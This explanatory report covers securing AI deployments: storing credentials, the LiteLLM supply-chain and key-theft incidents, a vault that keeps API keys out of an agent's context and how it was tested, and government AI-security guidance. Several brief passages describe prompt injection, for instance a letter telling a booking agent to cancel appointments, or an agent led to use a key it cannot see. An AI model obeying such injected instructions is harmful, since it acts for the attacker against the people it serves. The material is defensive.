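LiteLLM says it stopped signing releases with a stored key on 15 November. A thief can no longer copy that key and sign files elsewhere, but this change alone wouldn't have stopped the October release, because LiteLLM's own process signed that release.

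### Four places to keep a secret

Many services still accept only a permanent key, so the operator has to keep it somewhere. The usual places differ in what an attacker gets by running code inside the program that uses the key:

| Place | What the attacker gets | What the attacker doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | All the program's environment variables at once | Secrets belonging only to other programs |
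| Mounted file | Every file the program can read | Files that only other accounts can read |
| Secret store | Every secret the program may request | Secrets the store refuses to this program |
| Broker that makes the call itself | Any call the broker permits, for as long as the attacker controls the program | The key |

Secrets in environment variables are the easiest to steal. In the LiteLLM gateway attack that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the attacker read all the variables from one file that Linux provides for each process. A program also normally passes its variables to any program it starts, so a key can reach an image converter that has no use for it.

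A mounted file doesn't spread this way, but a flaw that lets outsiders read files can expose it even if they can't run code. OSV's *LiteLLM* describes a minor example in the gateway's connection test, which would read a local file named in the request. Only an administrator or someone with similar rights could use the test, so the severity score of 2.1 is reasonable.

A secret store is a separate service that gives secrets to programs it has authenticated. It can record each request, and the operator can cut off the gateway without searching every machine for copies of its keys, but the store can't keep those keys from an attacker inside the gateway. A store improves security more if it creates a new database password for each request and deletes it an hour later.

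A broker keeps the key and makes the outside call on the program's behalf. An AI gateway does this for the applications behind it, which never receive the model provider's key. The broker still has to keep the key in one of the other three places, so if an attacker takes over the broker, the earlier table row for that place applies.

### Keeping keys out of a language model's context

A broker is also useful for AI agents, because a key in an agent's prompt can leak through logs or prompt injection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that keeps keys out of the model's context. The researchers tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI.

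The vault stores a record, called a connector, for each outside service. A connector contains the service's web address, the key and the name of the request header that carries it. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier. When the code sends a request to the connector's address, the vault adds the key after the request has left the code's control. It adds nothing to requests for other addresses.

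The group tested this on 27 September 2026 by running code in the product's sandbox. One experiment used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The researchers decided in advance what each test should show:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code had supplied no key.
- The code found no key in its 20 environment variables, in the requests it had prepared or in 12 common locations for credential files.
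- Three websites that send back whatever they receive showed no key.
- OpenAI's API replied that the request had no key, even while the GitHub connector was attached.
- Amazon's and Google's metadata services, which could have supplied cloud credentials, didn't respond within six seconds.

All 16 tests had the expected security result. Without the successful GitHub request, the other results might only have shown that the sandbox had no working connection.

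The FRED connector didn't work because it was set up to put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the URL. The group scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so this failure didn't lower the perfect score. But the FRED experiment is less convincing because that connector never completed a real request.

The group also didn't test some of the more difficult attacks, such as redirects, which defeated LMDeploy's check on image links, or a malicious service that returns the key in its reply. The results support the basic design, but a customer would want an outside team to attack the product before relying on it.

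Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgment to score the risk from eight threats on a scale of 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for an over-privileged connector fell only from 20 to 15, because a key that can delete a repository can still do so when the vault attaches it. Prompt injection's score fell from 25 to 12, but an agent that can't see the key can still follow an attacker's instruction to use it.

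The hospital's model only writes summaries, so it needs no keys in its context and no vault. If the hospital later used an agent to book follow-up appointments, a broker could hold the booking system's password and allow the agent to create one appointment for the patient named in the letter. The broker would have to enforce this limit in ordinary code, because a letter could contain instructions to book or cancel something else.

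### Attackers who stay inside

A short-lived credential is a weak defence against an attacker who still controls the program, since they can request a new one whenever the old one expires. The October malware in LiteLLM was designed to exploit this. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that on cloud machines the malware requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. It also installed a back door through which an attacker could return for more.

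*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates the secret-stealing workflows to 11 days before the malicious release, which matches LiteLLM's account. An attacker who controlled the hospital's letter application for 11 days could use a series of 15-minute credentials to copy 22,000 incoming letters, but couldn't open the archive of 1.46 million. Restricting which resources a credential can access limits the damage throughout an intrusion, whereas a short lifetime mostly protects against credentials that a thief has copied and taken elsewhere.

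Attackers take copies of credentials elsewhere often enough to matter. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's finding that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the package. A credential valid for 15 minutes and stolen in the first hour would have expired by then. But the attacker could respond by testing credentials automatically as they arrive, so defenders can't safely assume that the next attack will include the delay seen in October.

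Short-lived credentials also make an attacker return to the compromised machine to request new ones. This gives the operator more chances to notice the attack, but only if someone reviews those requests. Limits on outgoing connections can stop the attacker from sending the new credentials out.

### Brokers as targets

If one broker holds every key, a single break-in can expose them all, as happened with the LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated. Brokers can also leak keys by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway could copy request headers, including users' API keys, into its spending logs and monitoring data. This happened when a custom content filter returned the whole request as its result, and it made the keys visible to people who were supposed to see only costs and performance.

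Giving each application its own copy of the keys is usually worse than keeping them in a broker. With ten applications, an attacker has ten programs to try, and some of them will read untrusted files. A broker is the better choice if it is simpler than the programs it serves and harder to reach. A broker that only checks each request against a list, adds a key and forwards it has much less code to exploit than LiteLLM's gateway, which includes a feature for testing outside tools.

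Operators can also limit the damage from a break-in by splitting credentials among separate brokers. The hospital's gateway needs the key for the outside model company, but not the database password or the hub token. If the hospital put all three in the same broker, an attacker who broke into the gateway could reach patient records.

Microsoft recommends limiting the gateway's database account to the tables it needs. This wouldn't have prevented the theft from LiteLLM's database, because the gateway has to read the tables that the attacker copied. It would protect other tables if the same database held any.

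### Rotation, revocation and outages

Rotation replaces a secret with a new one, and revocation makes the old one stop working. SOCRadar traces the March attack on LiteLLM to a credential that someone had rotated but not fully revoked. The new credential gave no protection because the attackers still had the old one.

For a planned change, operators can reduce the risk of stopping a forgotten program by having two valid keys for a while:

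1. Create the new key and leave the old one working.
2. Give the new key to each program.
3. Watch the service's log until nothing has used the old key for some time, including programs that run only once a month.
4. Revoke the old key.

After a leak there's no time for the third step, because the thief can use the old key until it is revoked. The operator has to revoke it at once and repair whatever breaks. If the hospital revoked the letter application's database password, summaries would stop for perhaps an hour and staff would read the original letters. That is much less harmful than leaving patient records exposed. A hospital that has practised the change will probably be less reluctant to make it.

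Workload identity makes rotation automatic but can also cause outages. If the letter application renews a 15-minute credential when 5 minutes remain, it can survive only a 5-minute failure of the issuing service. If it renews a one-hour credential halfway through, it can survive a 30-minute failure. An hour may be the better choice for a service that doctors depend on, provided the credential gives access to only one folder.

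### Scanning before a commit

A scanner can check a developer's changes for secrets before Git commits them or before GitHub accepts them. This is the best time to catch a key, because no outsider has seen it and the developer can simply remove it.

The scanner can miss passwords with no standard format, and developers can usually turn off a check that runs on their own machines. It is hard to measure how many leaks such scanners prevent because a blocked commit leaves no public trace. People can ignore later warnings, as with the tokens that Gu and colleagues found despite Hugging Face's scanner. LiteLLM noticed its leaked master key quickly, but an attacker still used it months later, so a scanner's warning is only useful if someone has the job of revoking the key.

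Dholakia and Jaff write that after March, LiteLLM added zizmor, a tool that checks build scripts for mistakes such as unpinned dependencies and exposed credentials. It can find a script that gives a token to the wrong step, which a search for the token's text would miss.

### Spending limits and a key for each team

In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense. Wiz said the October attacker's behaviour matched this pattern because it included checking which AI models the stolen Amazon accounts could use. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, but by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to it.

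A spending limit caps this kind of loss. If the hospital normally spends $20 a day with an outside model company and sets a daily limit of $50, a thief could cost it at most $4,500 in 90 days. The limit doesn't protect data, and a thief can use it to interrupt the service, because using up the day's budget blocks the hospital's own requests.

Microsoft advises giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, instead of sharing the gateway's master key. The gateway's records then show which team a leaked key belonged to. The gateway can enforce these limits only on requests that pass through it. The attacker in Microsoft's LiteLLM case also took provider keys, which work without the gateway, so the hospital needs to set a second limit in its account with the model provider.

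## What official guidance asks for, and how far it is followed

Governments and standards bodies have published several documents on securing AI systems that recommend many of the controls described so far. Few of these documents create legal duties for an organisation that only runs a model. Data protection law requires the hospital to protect patients' letters whatever software it uses, but as of late 2026 none of the documents below requires it to sandbox a decoder or replace a stored key.

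### Status and legal force

The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) fits the hospital's situation best, because it is for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. The NSA wrote it with CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is advice and has no legal force of its own. An NSA press release (2024) says it is intended for owners of US national security systems and defence contractors, so a hospital has to decide which parts are worth adopting. According to TechInformed, the NSA and allied agencies have since issued guidance on the AI supply chain, which still refers readers to the 2024 document.

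The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions are requirements only for organisations that choose to follow it. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which kept most of the wording. ETSI (2025) adopted the result, EN 304 223, as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it, but this doesn't oblige companies to follow it.

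ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard, EN 304 223, as positioned to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act. But a harmonised standard gives a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal has published it, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The Estonian standards body's page for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. On this evidence, a company that follows the standard can't presume that it complies with the Act.

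NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and other organisations may. Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects controls for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST (2026) planned to release the first overlay for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project page as updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than a discussion draft from January. The main change since then is the project's new name, adopted after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The January draft covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures. The overlay for generative AI, which the hospital would need, is still to come.

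Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties don't apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change what the system does. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The hospital's system might fall under Article 15 if it qualified as a medical device.

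The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or by other means. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and excludes AI systems built on those models, so it does not apply to the hospital.

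*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. The levels have no legal force, but AI companies use them to describe how well they protect their models.

### Files, isolation and credentials

| Document | Untrusted files and input | Isolation | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
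| NSA, 2024 | Inspect models in a separate zone; check signatures and checksums; validate and sanitise all input | Run models in hardened containers or virtual machines; use firewall allowlists | Multifactor authentication; separate administrator access; a credential management system "if possible" |
| UK government and ETSI, 2025 | Assess outside components; justify any that are poorly documented; check and sanitise inputs | Separate environments for development and tuning | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
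| NIST, January 2026 draft | Input validation and approved formats, listed without AI-specific text | Process isolation and system partitioning, also without such text | A separate identity for each pipeline and service, limited to particular data and models |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resist manipulated inputs, poisoned data and poisoned components, where appropriate | No specific method | No specific method |
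| *Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025 | Deployed systems are outside its scope | Sandboxes around models | Strong access control, especially for unreleased weights |
| RAND, 2024 | Harden the interfaces that give access to weights | Keep weights on a few closely controlled systems | Reduce the number of people with access |

NSA advises operators to inspect a new model in a secure development zone before running it on their main network, using scanners "if and when available". The separate zone is the more dependable safeguard because scanners miss some malicious models. The guidance also suggests encrypting safetensors files to protect their integrity and confidentiality, but only some forms of encryption detect changes to a file, and there is no point in hiding a model that anyone can download. The hospital would do better to check a signature or a hash.

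The advice on requests is much vaguer. NSA recommends validating all input and gives prompt injection as its example, although validation works badly against an instruction written in ordinary language. The guidance doesn't mention image or video decoders, where validation and isolation help more. ETSI's advice is more useful for this problem. It tells developers to manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need, and gives the example of a multimodal model used for only one kind of data. The hospital could apply this by refusing video, which would have blocked the vLLM video attack.

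The two documents differ most clearly on isolation. NSA tells operators to sandbox the environment where a model runs, while ETSI requires separate environments only for development and tuning. A hospital could meet ETSI's provision and still open email attachments in the program that holds its database password. ETSI's broader duty to withstand unexpected inputs might lead a careful operator to keep the attachments and the password in separate programs, but an assessor would have to argue that the duty requires this.

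NSA's guidance on credentials concentrates on people who log in. The attackers in the LiteLLM cases mostly stole credentials that programs held, and multifactor authentication does little to protect a token that a program sends automatically. NIST's draft addresses this better. It suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs separate identities, each restricted to specific datasets, models and computing resources. The draft doesn't list any controls from the catalogue's section on passwords and authentication, presumably because it assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate importance.

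The NSA also recommends two-person control over access to model weights. Such a rule works only if the system can verify that two different people are involved. The October attacker got around this kind of check by using a second stolen token to approve a LiteLLM release.

### Principles and controls that someone can test

An assessor can easily test some of ETSI's provisions, such as the requirement that developers publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. Others depend on judgement, because the standard says developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs but doesn't specify which inputs or how much damage is acceptable. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity.

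The NIST catalogue is easier to test against because each control is numbered, and many have values for the organisation to set, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An assessor can check whether the hospital's inference server and letter application share an account. The AI-specific text is less strict because NIST often writes that organisations "consider" a measure, so an organisation could consider separate identities, decide against them and still have followed the guidance.

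Article 15 is the least specific. Words like "appropriate" let the law cover both a hospital device and a recruitment system without prescribing the same controls for each. Until harmonised standards specify the details, providers have to work out for themselves what would satisfy a regulator.

### Who has to act

ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator as an organisation responsible for deploying or maintaining one. The hospital is both, because it adapts an open-weight model and runs the result. If it followed the standard, it would have to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, test its incident and recovery plans, and do the operator's security testing before deployment.

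The standard applies less clearly to the maintainers of vLLM, because an inference server isn't a model and becomes part of an AI system only when somebody uses it in one. Under the standard, vLLM would probably count as an external component, which the hospital has to assess. But the hospital is much less likely to find a decoder flaw than the people who wrote the software.

The NSA tells operators to require a threat model from the AI system's main developer. A company that buys a system can put this requirement in the contract, but a hospital that downloads free model weights usually has nobody to ask. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models.

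### Which attackers the documents assume

RAND defines its levels by the attacker that each should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

An outside team could therefore try to disprove a company's claim to meet level 3. ETSI sets a baseline without ranking attackers, and NIST links its controls to types of attack, such as poisoning or evasion. NIST is revising the list of attacks that those controls refer to. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) invited comments until 18 December on a new draft that focuses on AI agents.

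RAND's levels and the EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* mostly address theft of the model. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the chapter as requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity" against unauthorised release, access or theft, including by insiders. NSA also calls weights a particularly critical component. This focus suits a laboratory whose unreleased model was very expensive to train. The hospital's original model is already public, though, so a thief would want the letters and credentials around it, and a high RAND level for the weights wouldn't show that the hospital had protected those. The adapted version needs more protection if the hospital trained it on patients' letters, because a model can reveal some of its training data.

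### Commitments and verified practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's safety and security measures with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies. For most measures, at least five companies had made relevant statements. These statements show that the measures aren't new to the industry, but not that the controls work.

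Some companies go further and report the security controls they have installed. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It said the controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The announcement is more specific than a promise, but it is still the company's own account. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 instead recommends the RAND security levels that should apply to models with particular dangerous capabilities.

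Public independent evidence is much rarer. Trail of Bits' published audit of safetensors is a good example because it lists each fault and whether Hugging Face fixed it, but it covered only one library. ETSI recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, report 123 responses to the consultation on the UK code. Of these, 80% supported the government's approach, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. All respondents chose to take part, and their support doesn't show how many have applied the code.

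Changes to the defaults of widely used software are better evidence, because anyone can check them and they reach people who never read official guidance. PyTorch turned on `weights_only` by default, vLLM turned off prompt embeddings, and Amazon made its safer metadata service standard on new machine types. Ray added authentication but left it off by default. The vLLM change followed a reported flaw, as did the removal of Pickle from internal messages in LMDeploy and LMCache. These changes should not be credited to official guidance without evidence that the developers were following it.

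Practice with credentials looks worse, since most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026. This finding covers all kinds of software and is not direct evidence about organisations that follow the guidance, but it shows that many owners do not revoke leaked secrets, even though nobody disputes that they should.

### Whether AI needs its own security rules

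The UK government argues that AI needs its own code of practice because it differs from other software, citing data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. Ordinary secure coding doesn't solve these problems.

The opposing argument is that AI systems fail mostly where other software fails, and that new rules distract from applying the old ones. Much of the support for this argument comes from NSA, although its document is specific to AI. NSA states that "AI systems are software systems" and that the security requirements for IT environments apply to them too. It also advises making the same person accountable for AI security and the organisation's general cybersecurity, which would make it harder for an AI project to bypass the usual checks.

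The UK government and NIST both build their AI guidance on existing guidance. The UK government tells readers to treat its AI code as an addendum to its code for software. After the consultation, it tied the AI code's principles more closely to AI risks, particularly where they referred to software requirements. NIST starts from its existing catalogue of controls and assumes that an organisation has already put the ordinary ones in place.

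The case for established security practices is stronger for attacks on deployment software. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975, and neither Ray's open job service nor LiteLLM's unrevoked key involved anything specific to machine learning. Rules about data poisoning wouldn't have prevented either attack. An organisation with limited time should therefore fix its exposed ports and stored keys before it writes a separate AI security policy.

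AI-specific guidance is still useful where people fail to recognise an old problem in a new form. A hospital's IT department may forbid staff to run programs from strangers but allow them to download a model, because it thinks of a model as data. If guidance explains that a model saved as a Pickle file can run commands when loaded, the department can apply its existing rule to the download. Prompt injection requires new rules that limit what the model's output can do, because no established control reliably separates instructions from other text in a model's input.
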